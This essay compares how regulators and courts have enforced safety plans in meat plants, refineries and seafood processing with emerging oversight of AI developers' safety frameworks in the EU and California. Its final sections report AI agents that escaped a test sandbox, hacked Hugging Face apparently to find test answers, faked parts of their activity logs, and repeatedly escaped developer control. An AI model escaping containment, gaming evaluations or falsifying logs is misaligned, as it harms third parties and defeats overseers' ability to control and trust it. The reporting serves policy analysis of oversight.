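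A statistical alarm should have helped, but the plant's rate of public health violations was too low to set it off. That rate depends partly on how many checks find nothing wrong. Ten violations in 300 checks is a rate of 3.3%. If the inspectors make another 300 checks and find nothing wrong, the rate falls to 1.7%, though the plant is as dirty as before. The rate also doesn't show whether inspectors found ten unrelated lapses or the same lapse ten times, and a repeated lapse is the better sign that the plan doesn't work.

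Product tests gave false reassurance. FSIS sampled the plant's products once a month, its highest routine frequency. If 1% of packages were contaminated (an invented figure), 12 monthly samples would have a 0.99¹² ≈ 89% chance of all coming back clean. Specialists took 81 samples in late July, at the height of the investigation, and only one was positive, from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. All 20 product samples were negative. FSIS acknowledges that its monthly sampling did not identify the problem.

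Since the outbreak, inspectors have checked every ready-to-eat plant each week for specific warning signs, such as new construction, condensation, leaking roofs, cracked floors and positive *Listeria* results from the company's own tests. District offices and supervisors review the results for systemic problems. These checks resemble OSHA's question lists, and they are probably a better remedy than telling inspectors to be more alert, because asking the same questions every week makes a recurring fault easy to see. At Jarratt, they might also have drawn attention to the smokehouses that the plant was rebuilding in May 2024. FSIS prioritised in-depth assessments of plants that rely on sanitation alone. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes a further testing programme in the same series of changes.

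FSIS was reviewing its own performance, so an independent account would be valuable. *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation* (Henderson, 2024) reported that the Department of Agriculture's Inspector General had opened an inquiry in October 2024 into how the agency handled the repeated violations. According to WGAN, the inquiry would also examine whether state inspections had properly reduced the risk. In June 2026, Marler complained in *Twenty months on, questions remain over DOJ and USDA response* that the public still had no answers. He had also asked the department about the state of any criminal investigation, and he calls the 78-page reply a "non-answer" (LexBlog, 2026).

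### What counts as a visit to an AI developer?

An official could adapt the meat inspector's routine to an AI developer. Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The official would pick one released model, as the inspector picks one batch, and trace how it moved through the company.

**Test logs** contain the testers' questions, the model's answers and the grade for each answer. The official can see from them whether the team tested the version it released and whether it left out a run that went badly. The official can also regrade a sample. If 2% of the answers that the developer graded harmless actually give dangerous help, an official who rereads 150 of those answers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

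**Decision records** show who approved the release, when, and on what evidence. If managers approved it on Monday and the test results arrived on Thursday, the results can't have influenced the decision. The equivalent in a meat plant is the pre-shipment review, in which someone has to look at the records before the meat goes out.

Interviews reveal whether staff understand the framework. An official could separately ask the person who runs the biology tests and the manager who decides on releases which test result would stop a release. If their answers differ, the threshold isn't working, however clearly the framework defines it.

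An official with access to the model itself can repeat a test, provided the developer has kept the version that was tested. In this respect AI is easier to inspect than food, since an inspector can't rerun the cooking of yesterday's roast beef. The official can also try an attack that the framework doesn't mention, much as a food inspector can measure a piece of meat that the operator would never have picked.

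The company could send much of this evidence electronically, so the official may not need to be on site to review all of it. But a formal request for documents only works if the official knows what to ask for. Someone who spends weeks among the staff may learn of a cancelled test that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Evaluators and officials inside the company

The EU's AI Office is studying this kind of access. In late November 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluation", planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified, independent outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, so that they can assess systemic risks.

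Most of the details are still open. The AI Office is asking whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models the developer uses only in-house, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. They might stay permanently, come for a fixed term or return periodically. The Office also asks who should assess their qualifications, and how to settle a dispute if evaluators want to widen their investigation partway through. A developer that could veto any change of scope could keep evaluators from investigating a problem they had begun to suspect.

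Hungary wants to go further. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts (Bede 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The team would assess a model's risks while the company was still developing and testing it, and could slow or stop development if it judged the model dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for independent experts to take part in development and testing. But Tanács argued that voluntary commitments by companies aren't enough and that governments have to take over these initiatives.

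An inspector who can enter only when the company agrees may miss the release that most needs inspecting. Anthropic's conduct lends this some support. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that a few days later Amodei committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. She allows that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but in each case the company decided whether outsiders got access.

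The power to stop work would fill a gap that Jarratt exposed, where inspectors recorded problems for years and nobody acted on them as a whole. But a resident team would also need to know what justifies stopping, and for now developers largely set those criteria themselves. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that OpenAI applied the rule as described, but whoever sets the standard would have to decide whether to require it of every developer.

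### Secrecy, security and capture

An evaluator with an employee's access would learn training methods that are very valuable to competitors, and might later go to work for one of them. The AI Office has raised the possibility of cooling-off periods, which would delay such a move. Developers will also want to black out parts of the evaluators' reports, and some of what they remove will be embarrassing rather than secret. Another of the Office's ideas is to include a note in each report on what was removed and whether it affects the conclusions. This seems a good compromise, as long as the evaluator writes the note, not the developer.

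Employees who know that an official reads their messages may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the decision records less useful. Protecting people who raise concerns would help, but it won't make everyone candid.

Security is a serious worry because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each evaluator gives spies one more person to bribe or hack. A few evaluators add little risk at a company where hundreds of employees have similar access, but an evaluator who moves between developers could expose several of them. Developers can limit the danger by having evaluators work on company machines and take nothing away. For security, embedding evaluators may be safer than sending a copy of the model to a government laboratory. Political objections are harder to manage, since many leading developers are American and the US government may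 not welcome European officials inside them.

Inspectors can also be captured, meaning that they come to share the outlook of the company they inspect or hope for a job there. Working alongside the same people every day also makes it awkward to accuse them of recklessness. The usual precaution is rotation, which the AI Office is also considering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, has long limited them to seven years at one site. However, each new inspector needs months to learn where the problems tend to be. Rotation also wouldn't have solved the problem at Jarratt, where the inspectors were independent enough to write 69 noncompliance records in a year but needed someone above them to review the records as a whole.

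Resident teams would also take a lot of people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Placing a resident team of four at each of ten developers would occupy practically the whole unit. Ten inspections a year on the scale of OSHA's refinery programme would take 10,000 hours, or about six people's work, so the AI Office could start those with its current staff.

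## How courts have ruled on food and refinery plans

If a company contests an inspector's finding that its plan is inadequate, the regulator has to persuade a judge, who probably knows less about the subject than either side does. In the American cases that follow, regulators usually won when a company had nothing in writing and usually lost when it had written something weak.

OSHA lost nearly all of its case over a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, operated by BP and owned by a joint venture called BP-Husky. Inspectors spent the autumn of 2009 there as part of the national refinery programme. OSHA then proposed $2.87 million in penalties for 65 alleged violations of the PSM rule, all of which it called willful. An administrative law judge heard 19 days of evidence in 2012 and upheld five of them, at $7,000 each. In September 2018 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent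 body that hears appeals in OSHA cases, threw out those five and upheld two that the judge had rejected. The combined penalty for the two was $7,000.

### A valve set at 100 psi

Of the 56 items that reached the review commission, 20 concerned a loss of pressure in the pipes leading to relief valves, which are the last protection against a vessel bursting. A relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set point and closes when the pressure at the valve falls to a lower one. Both sides assumed that the gap between these two pressures, called the blowdown, was 7% of the set pressure for the valves in this case. A valve set to open at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) would therefore close at 93 psi.

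When the valve opens, material rushes through the pipe from the vessel, and friction lowers the pressure at the valve. If the vessel is at 100 psi and the drop is 3 psi, the valve is at 97 psi and stays open. A drop of 8 psi leaves 92 psi at the valve, which shuts even though the vessel is still at 100. The flow stops, the pressure at the valve climbs back to 100 psi, and the valve opens again. Engineers call this rapid opening and closing "chatter". It can break the valve and release hot hydrocarbons.

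The process safety management (PSM) rule makes employers document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but doesn't define the phrase. OSHA said the only accepted practice was to keep the pressure drop to 3% of the set pressure. The American Petroleum Institute's standard said the drop "should not exceed 3 percent", but also that "an engineering analysis" of how the valve performed might justify a higher figure. BP's policy for existing valves allowed up to 7%, as long as the drop stayed within the blowdown, and BP described that comparison as its engineering analysis. Six weeks after the inspectors arrived, BP lowered the limit to 5%.

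The table applies four of the pressure drops that OSHA cited to a valve set at 100 psi.

| Pressure drop | Pressure at the open valve | OSHA's 3% limit | BP's 7% limit | BP's later 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 96.8 psi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 5.0% | 95.0 psi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 6.3% | 93.7 psi | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 8.8% | 91.2 psi | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The valve with a 5% drop has 2 psi to spare before it closes. It fails OSHA's test and passes both of the company's.

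OSHA had a decent argument for a single low limit. Its expert witness, an engineer named Hamlin, had managed a study of relief valves for the American Petroleum Institute, in which seven refineries reported 45 releases caused by unstable valves. Hamlin also told the judge that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the electricity industry spent $30 million trying to predict which valves would chatter and concluded that nobody could. If chatter cannot be predicted, a strict limit is prudent. An inspector can also check it with one calculation.

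BP replied that fixing an existing valve means shutting down and restarting a unit, which is dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Steve Cloutier, formerly BP's technical authority on relief systems, said the company had to decide whether leaving a valve as it was would be worse than fixing it.

The review commission decided the point mostly on the wording of the industry standard. OSHA argued that no refinery could use the "engineering analysis" option because the American Petroleum Institute had never explained how to do one. The commissioners answered that the standard didn't require any particular method. They also thought it would have been pointless for the institute to add the option in 1994, and reaffirm it in 2003 and 2011, if nobody could use it. The 3% limit was therefore one accepted practice, but OSHA had not proved that it was the only one.

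### What OSHA lost by insisting on one right answer

To win, OSHA must prove that a rule applies, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or should have known of the problem. BP did not have to prove that its valves were safe. Hamlin had explained that engineers install only what they are nearly certain will work, but a judge can't penalise a company for failing to prove safety when the law requires the regulator to prove a violation.

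OSHA could probably have met that burden for some of the valves. Georges Melhem, who testified for BP, had advised BP's Texas City refinery in 2008 that a 7% limit left no margin for error, and had recommended 5%. Cloutier agreed that a margin was necessary. Five of the eleven valves had drops above 5%, and three of those exceeded BP's original 7%. A company would find it very hard to defend a valve that exceeds the company's own limit, but OSHA had not accused BP of exceeding its own limit.

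The two commissioners in the majority acknowledged the evidence might show that nothing above 5% was good practice in 2009. They declined to decide whether it did, because OSHA had argued from its opening statement to its last brief that 3% was the only acceptable limit. BP might have called other witnesses if it had known it needed to defend 5% or 7%.

The third commissioner, Cynthia Attwood, thought this was too narrow. The citation accused BP of not following accepted practice, and BP had defended its own limits at length. Attwood would have upheld ten items covering the five valves above 5%, because BP had assessed the risk of running them until the next shutdown but had done nothing to reduce it. She also rejected the trial judge's view that OSHA was turning a flexible rule into a rigid one. She reasoned that an employer's method can be bad even when the rule lets the employer choose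 it. But even Attwood would have cleared BP on the valves at or below 5%, because OSHA had not shown what was wrong with BP's analysis of them.

Attwood's approach would have cost BP at most $35,000. OSHA had counted each valve's pair of items as one violation when setting penalties, five valves were involved, and the maximum for a "serious" violation was $7,000. The $2.87 million depended on proving that the violations were willful, which raised the maximum to $70,000 each. Willfulness requires conscious disregard of the law or plain indifference to safety, but BP was spending $6 million on a review of all 1,800 relief valves at the refinery. OSHA's main loss was a precedent for finding a company's own engineering analysis inadequate.

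OSHA had taken all its pressure-drop figures from BP's review. The trial judge criticised this, because companies may stop looking for faults if inspectors turn the results into citations. The review commission allowed the evidence because the PSM rule required BP to collect the information anyway.

By 2016 OSHA's enforcement policy acknowledged that a process can have more than one accepted practice. An AI regulator could easily repeat the earlier mistake of recognizing only one. If the EU's AI Office told a judge that only one way of testing for dangerous biological knowledge reflected the state of the art, the developer could defeat the claim by pointing to one respectable alternative. The Office would do better to explain what the developer's test misses.

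### Complying with a weak recommendation

The remaining 36 items turned on narrower points.

| Alleged fault | Items | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valves too small, or with too much pressure on the outlet side | 5 | Rejected | BP had temporary protections in place |
| Undersized valve on a butane drum | 2 | Rejected | OSHA had not proved that the drum was in use |
| Heat exchangers without relief devices of their own | 18 | Rejected | OSHA had no evidence about BP's documents, and had not shown that the engineering code required devices there |
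| Buildings at risk in an explosion | 9 | Rejected | BP had done what its own reports recommended |
| Firefighting water connected to other systems | 2 | Upheld | BP had no analysis of the connections |

The dispute about buildings most clearly shows how a firm can comply with an inadequate document. BP studied the blast risk to its buildings in 1994 and 1995. OSHA said BP had therefore known for about 15 years that nine of them could collapse in an explosion. But the study reports only recommended that BP "consider" reducing the risk to those nine, and called for "a measured response". BP made modest changes, such as putting film on the windows and securing the light fittings, and moved people out of the buildings in most danger.

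The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission ruled that this was enough. OSHA had accused BP of failing to resolve the recommendations, so the commission called the danger of collapse "the wrong benchmark". In a footnote, the commissioners noted that other parts of the PSM rule require a hazard analysis to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards". OSHA could have used those provisions to challenge the reports themselves as too weak, but it had not cited BP under them.

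BP admitted that the undersized and overloaded valves fell short of accepted practice. On three of them, the outlet pressure exceeded 40% of the set pressure, when the usual limit was 10%. The commissioners still found no breach of the duty to document compliance. They read "document" as an act done at a particular time, which the rule's schedule sets at every five years, alongside the hazard analysis. An employer that finds a fault in between need not document compliance until the repair is done, as long as it protects workers in the meantime and makes the repair in good time.

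OSHA had added this flexibility in 1992, because shutting down a plant can be riskier than running it for a while with a known fault. That makes sense for a valve, but it also means that a company's safety information can be wrong for years without the company breaching its duty to document. Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information* notes a conflict with the EPA, which had copied OSHA's wording in 1996 so that one programme would satisfy both agencies. In January 2017 the EPA amended its copy to require companies to keep the information "up-to-date", and described this as a clarification. Five years is several generations of AI models, so a law on AI frameworks should specify how current the evidence has to be.

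OSHA won on the firefighting water. When the refinery opened in 1919, a single circuit supplied all its water. BP had been separating the firefighting pipes from the rest since the 1980s, but some connections remained, and oil products could in theory get into the firefighting water. BP's witnesses saw no credible risk, and the trial judge agreed. The commissioners reversed the ruling because the PSM rule presumes a hazard when equipment follows a design no longer in general use, so OSHA did not have to show that the connections were dangerous. The employer must determine and document that such equipment is safe. BP could not produce any such analysis, although its own audit had called for one a few months before the inspection.

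### How long a company can ignore its own engineers

Five to twelve engineers and managers may spend four to six weeks on a hazard analysis, and the employer must then resolve their recommendations "in a timely manner". In *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, made that duty much harder to enforce.

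Delek bought a refinery in Tyler, Texas, in 2005. OSHA inspected it in 2008 and found open recommendations from hazard analyses going back to 1994, and unanswered findings from a 2005 audit. By law, OSHA must issue a citation within six months of the "occurrence" of a violation. The judges held that the violation occurred once, when the company failed to respond in time, and rejected OSHA's argument that it continued for as long as the recommendations stayed open. Otherwise, they said, OSHA could penalise a company over a decades-old recommendation, and the six-month limit would mean very little.

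If a company should have answered its engineers' recommendation by 1 January and didn't, OSHA has until about 1 July to issue a citation. After that, the company is safe from a citation for the missed deadline, even if it still hasn't answered. If inspectors visit once every five years at a random time, they have a 10% chance of arriving during those six months. They also have to finish in that time. At Tyler, about six months passed between the start of the inspection and the citation, so at that pace inspectors would need to arrive almost immediately after 1 January.

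An employer may reject a recommendation if it has a good reason, so an open recommendation isn't always a sign of danger. The judges didn't decide whether a persisting danger, such as an unsafe machine, could count as a continuing violation, so OSHA could still argue that it does. Louisiana Law Blog points out that the time limit is five years for violations of the Clean Air Act, the law behind the EPA's chemical accident rule. A legislature could avoid the time limit problem by making companies list their unresolved recommendations every year, because each missing or false list would be a new violation.

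Delek lost on a third item, about a failure to inspect equipment that keeps hazardous vapour out of a control room. The rule was ambiguous about whether it covered that equipment, and the court deferred to OSHA's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court has since narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, in 2019, and ended deference to their readings of ambiguous statutes, in 2024. A new federal AI regulator would therefore have to defend its interpretation of a word like "appropriate" with little deference from the courts.

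### A checklist is not a procedure

Under the fair notice principle, the government can't punish people for breaking a rule they could not reasonably have understood. Companies often raise this principle against rules that let them choose how to comply. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in *Sanderson Farms, Incorporated v. OSHC* (2020). Of these refinery-rule cases, this one comes closest to judging the quality of a company's documents.

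Sanderson froze chickens in Waco, Texas, using more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, enough to bring the plant under the process safety management (PSM) rule. The rule requires "written procedures" for maintaining equipment. Sanderson produced an overview, a schedule and a stack of checklists. To check the ammonia level in one vessel, an employee compared a computer reading with a glass gauge and wrote "ok" if they matched, but the only written description of this check was the label "Vessel Level". The court called that "no procedure at all". For the emergency stop buttons, the documents lacked even an instruction to maintain them.

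Sanderson argued that OSHA had to prove its documents fell below industry practice. The court replied that OSHA needs such proof only when a rule is too general for an employer to know what to do, and that "written procedures" is clear enough. Sanderson had also promised "step-by-step" instructions in its own overview, so it plainly knew what a procedure was. The engineer who designed Sanderson's refrigeration system had written a letter saying that the inspections met industry standards. The judges were not persuaded, because he had not testified about how he reached that conclusion, he might have relied on instructions that nobody had produced in court, and the letter concerned a different part of the rule.

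The court used the same reasoning to decide that Sanderson had to test its stop buttons. Sanderson argued that the rule required only the tests that accepted engineering practice required, and that OSHA had not shown that any practice required these. The court read the rule as requiring testing in every case, with accepted practice determining only how the tests were done. OSHA would have lost under Sanderson's reading because it had no evidence that accepted practice required the tests.

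In the BP case, by contrast, OSHA tried to enforce a duty that the rule did not contain. It cited BP for lacking a manufacturer's form for a pressure vessel, and the judge dismissed that item. The rule doesn't mention the form. It lists eight kinds of information, only two of which appear on the form, and a BP engineer found the information elsewhere in half an hour.

The court ruled against Sanderson without deciding how much detail the rule required. It said it didn't need to, since Sanderson had written no instructions at all. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how good a procedure must be. OSHA would have faced a much harder case if the company had written a few poor sentences about each button.

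### Judging a plan by what comes out of the plant

A regulator could test the product instead of arguing about documents. FSIS tried this with raw ground beef, allowing no more than 7.5% of samples to contain *Salmonella*, a limit based on a national survey. Under its regulation, FSIS treated a plant that failed three rounds of tests as having failed to maintain an adequate HACCP plan, and would withdraw its inspectors.

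Supreme Beef, a Texas beef grinder, had 47% of its samples test positive in the first round and 20.8% in the second. While failing the third round, it promised to reach 7.5% within 180 days but did not explain how. The company sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors, and it won in the Fifth Circuit in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001).

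The meat inspection law lets the government act against meat that may have been "rendered injurious to health" because a plant prepared it in insanitary conditions. The court took "rendered" to mean that something harmful must happen to the meat inside the plant. Supreme Beef said that its *Salmonella* came in with the beef trimmings it bought, and the government did not dispute this. FSIS tested only the finished product, so it couldn't tell whether contamination came from the plant or its suppliers.

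Suppose one grinder buys meat that is 45% contaminated and carefully reduces that to 40%, while another buys meat that is 1% contaminated and sells it at 7%. The second grinder passes the test and the first fails, even though the second has the worse plan. FSIS responded that a sensible plan would include choosing better suppliers. That seems right for food safety, but the court held that the statute didn't cover what a plant buys.

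Testing the meat on arrival as well would not have made the standard lawful. American law did not treat *Salmonella* in raw beef as harmful in itself, because normal cooking kills it. FSIS therefore presented its test as a proxy for how well a plant controlled dangerous bacteria overall. But it never claimed that meat with more *Salmonella* also contained more of the bacteria that the law did treat as harmful, and it had said openly in its rulemaking that it aimed to reduce *Salmonella* itself.

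CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that USDA could no longer close plants for exceeding the Salmonella limit. Plants still needed adequate HACCP plans, but FSIS had lost a quick way to prove that a plan was inadequate. If an AI regulator judged frameworks by testing finished models, a company that had built on another developer's model could likewise argue that the fault came from that model. The statute would need to make the company responsible for what it chose to build on.

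### When a bad plan makes the fish illegal

Seafood law has the connection between plan and product that FSIS lacked. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, if a processor needs a HACCP plan but does not have and follow one that meets the rules, its fish counts as adulterated, even if the government finds nothing wrong with the fish.

The FDA relies on nearly the same statutory words as FSIS did. In 1977, another appeals court used those words to uphold an FDA rule on heating smoked fish, which stops bacteria from producing the toxin that causes botulism. The judges in the Supreme Beef case saw no conflict with their own ruling, because the FDA rule told companies how to treat fish in the plant and did not limit what they could buy. A HACCP plan likewise controls what a company does with its food.

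In *United States v. N.Y. Fish, Inc.* (2014), the government asked a federal judge in the Eastern District of New York to stop production at a Brooklyn plant that smoked salmon, mackerel and herring. The plant's plan did not identify histamine, a toxin that can build up in fish such as mackerel if they get too warm. The judge listed this among the plant's violations of federal food law, along with dirty slicers and standing water. An official could have found the omission by checking the plan against a list of seafood hazards.

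The judge granted the injunction, but not because of the omission alone. The FDA had inspected the plant seven times between 2006 and 2013. During a 2009 inspection, it found *Listeria monocytogenes* in 60 samples from around the building and in finished fish. The first company closed in 2012, and a second soon opened in the same building with several of the same staff and the same faulty HACCP records.

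Other seafood injunctions had similar histories. According to the Justice Department's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against Los Angeles Seafood Company*, the government's complaint alleged that seven inspections since 2006 all found violations of the HACCP or manufacturing rules. In the Justice Department's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against Maine-Based Seafood Company and Its Owner*, an official warned that failing to plan for common bacteria and toxins can endanger the public. That complaint also alleged insanitary conditions. The regulation would let the government act against a clean factory with a bad plan, but these cases don't show how a judge would rule. Enforcement was also slow, as FDA inspectors had noticed the missing histamine in January 2006, eight years before the injunction.

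### What an AI regulator would have to prove

California's SB 53 lacks most of what helped regulators win these cases. The Attorney General would carry the burden of proof, as OSHA did. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a topic, which is far less definite than a duty to have written procedures. If the state objected to a particular test, the developer could say it had no notice under the law that it should use another.

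A named outside standard would give developers that warning. OSHA won on the firefighting water partly because BP's own auditors had found that the connections did not meet two published standards. But SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards and does not make any of them binding. If the state relied on one, it would have to read the standard's exceptions as carefully as its main rule.

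The state would also need expert witnesses who can explain why the developer's reasoning fails. Melhem objected that BP's 7% limit left no margin, which a judge with no engineering training can understand. Hamlin insisted that everyone used 3%, but that was less useful once BP had pointed to an exception. A developer should expect little help from an outside firm's letter of approval if the person who wrote it won't testify about what they checked.

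Even with good experts, the state needs a legal consequence for a bad framework. New York's original RAISE Act had one, since an inadequate protocol did not meet the Act's definition of a protocol. Legislators could go as far as the seafood rule and make it unlawful to release a model without an adequate framework. The EU comes closer than California does, because Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. The AI Office could therefore use a weak framework as evidence that a developer had broken that duty.

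### Challenging the official who accepted the plan

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, must accept a plan before drilling starts, so a court can rule on whether the acceptance was lawful. *Santos v Tipakalippa* (2022) concerned an environmental plan, but NOPSEMA also decides whether to accept safety cases.

The energy company Santos planned to drill for gas north of the Tiwi Islands. Regulations allowed the regulator, NOPSEMA, to accept the plan only if it was reasonably satisfied that the plan met a list of criteria. One was that Santos had consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect. NOPSEMA accepted the plan in March 2022. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, said Santos had not consulted his people, who have traditional and spiritual ties to that part of the sea. A judge set the acceptance aside in September, and Santos had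 to stop drilling. In December the Full Federal Court dismissed the company's appeal, holding that those ties counted as interests.

Tipakalippa won because the plan had not given NOPSEMA a lawful basis for being satisfied, and did not have to prove that the drilling would harm anyone. The dispute took nine months, while the one over BP's valves took more than eight years from OSHA's citation to the final decision. A member of the public brought the case, whereas only the Attorney General could bring one under SB 53.

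Santos had reason to feel unfairly treated, because it started work under a plan the regulator had accepted and then learned that both had read the consultation rule too narrowly. The regulator did not accept a revised drilling plan until December 2023. Acceptance therefore gives a company less certainty than it seems to, especially when the criteria are vague. The judges ruled on whom Santos had to consult, not on whether its engineering was good enough. Courts are usually more reluctant to overrule a regulator on technical questions.

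That reluctance would help a regulator that refused a weak plan. If BP had needed OSHA to accept its 7% limit, BP would have had to explain the missing safety margin before relying on the valves. OSHA could have rejected the limit without proving that 3% was the only right answer.

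## The first enforcement actions against AI developers

Neither California nor the EU makes a developer get its framework accepted before it starts work, as Australia does with offshore drilling plans. Enforcement has therefore come later. In Europe it began with written questions. In California it began in earnest after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.)

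### Europe asks its first questions

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. They went to providers of general-purpose AI models, and those whose models have systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such providers, and now thinks the Office expects them to have:

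- checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk
- drafted the necessary documentation
- appointed a representative
- signed the Code of Practice, or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

Officials can mostly check these things, such as whether a provider has a representative, without judging their quality. The Article 55 questions could require them to judge quality, because that article requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If a developer describes a weak test in its answer, the Office can use that answer as evidence in a case against the developer.

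How much the Office learns depends on what it asks, as three invented requests show. "Do you have a safety framework?" tests only whether the document exists. "Send us every result that your framework required for your latest model" tests compliance. "Which attacks would your tests miss, and how do you know?" tests adequacy, but it takes a specialist to judge the answer. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may bring in facts that officials wouldn't have known to ask for.

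The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their models. Officials can use the answers to such questions to identify a weak framework indirectly. For example, if a developer promised constant monitoring in its framework but learned of an incident from the victim, officials know that the monitoring failed. But asking questions is only a way to gather evidence, and none of the Commission's questions are known to have led to a finding that a framework was inadequate.

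### Twelve missing scores

In California, outsiders were the first to allege breaches of SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered a February accusation that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

The September allegations concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company had published in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published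 no tiers with any of the three releases, so 12 were missing.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical", the highest level. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how the company's existing practices align with particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

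If the Midas Project is right about the facts, this case is easy to prove, because OpenAI made a specific promise. An official would only have to look for the 12 scores. OpenAI might say it had assigned them internally, but SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

SB 53 would help much less if OpenAI published all 12 scores but based them on weak tests that its framework allowed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under the law it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

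### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, with their usual safety filters turned off. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The state says about 700 agents took part and the attack lasted two and a half days. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

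SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it did not qualify because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic, and because the agents were taking part in a safety evaluation.

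The second reason is weaker than it looks. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident, and the exemption covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing for hacking, but METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that OpenAI had to report this, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

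Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is defending his own work, but his claim is plausible for incident reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered some cases in which a model acted on its own, even if no one was injured. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but it is much harder to say whether an auditor would have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

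OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate the break-in, but at the company's request they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Any outside judgment of those things would have to come from the state.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on the 30th. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry. Under a binding agreement that Bonta signed when OpenAI restructured in 2025, the company already had to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the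 Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's framework. Bonta still complains that OpenAI withheld details and answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Unlike FSIS, which can halt a meat plant's work itself, Bonta has to persuade a judge to halt OpenAI's.

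### Two claims in one complaint

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and the state has used it against polluters, among others.

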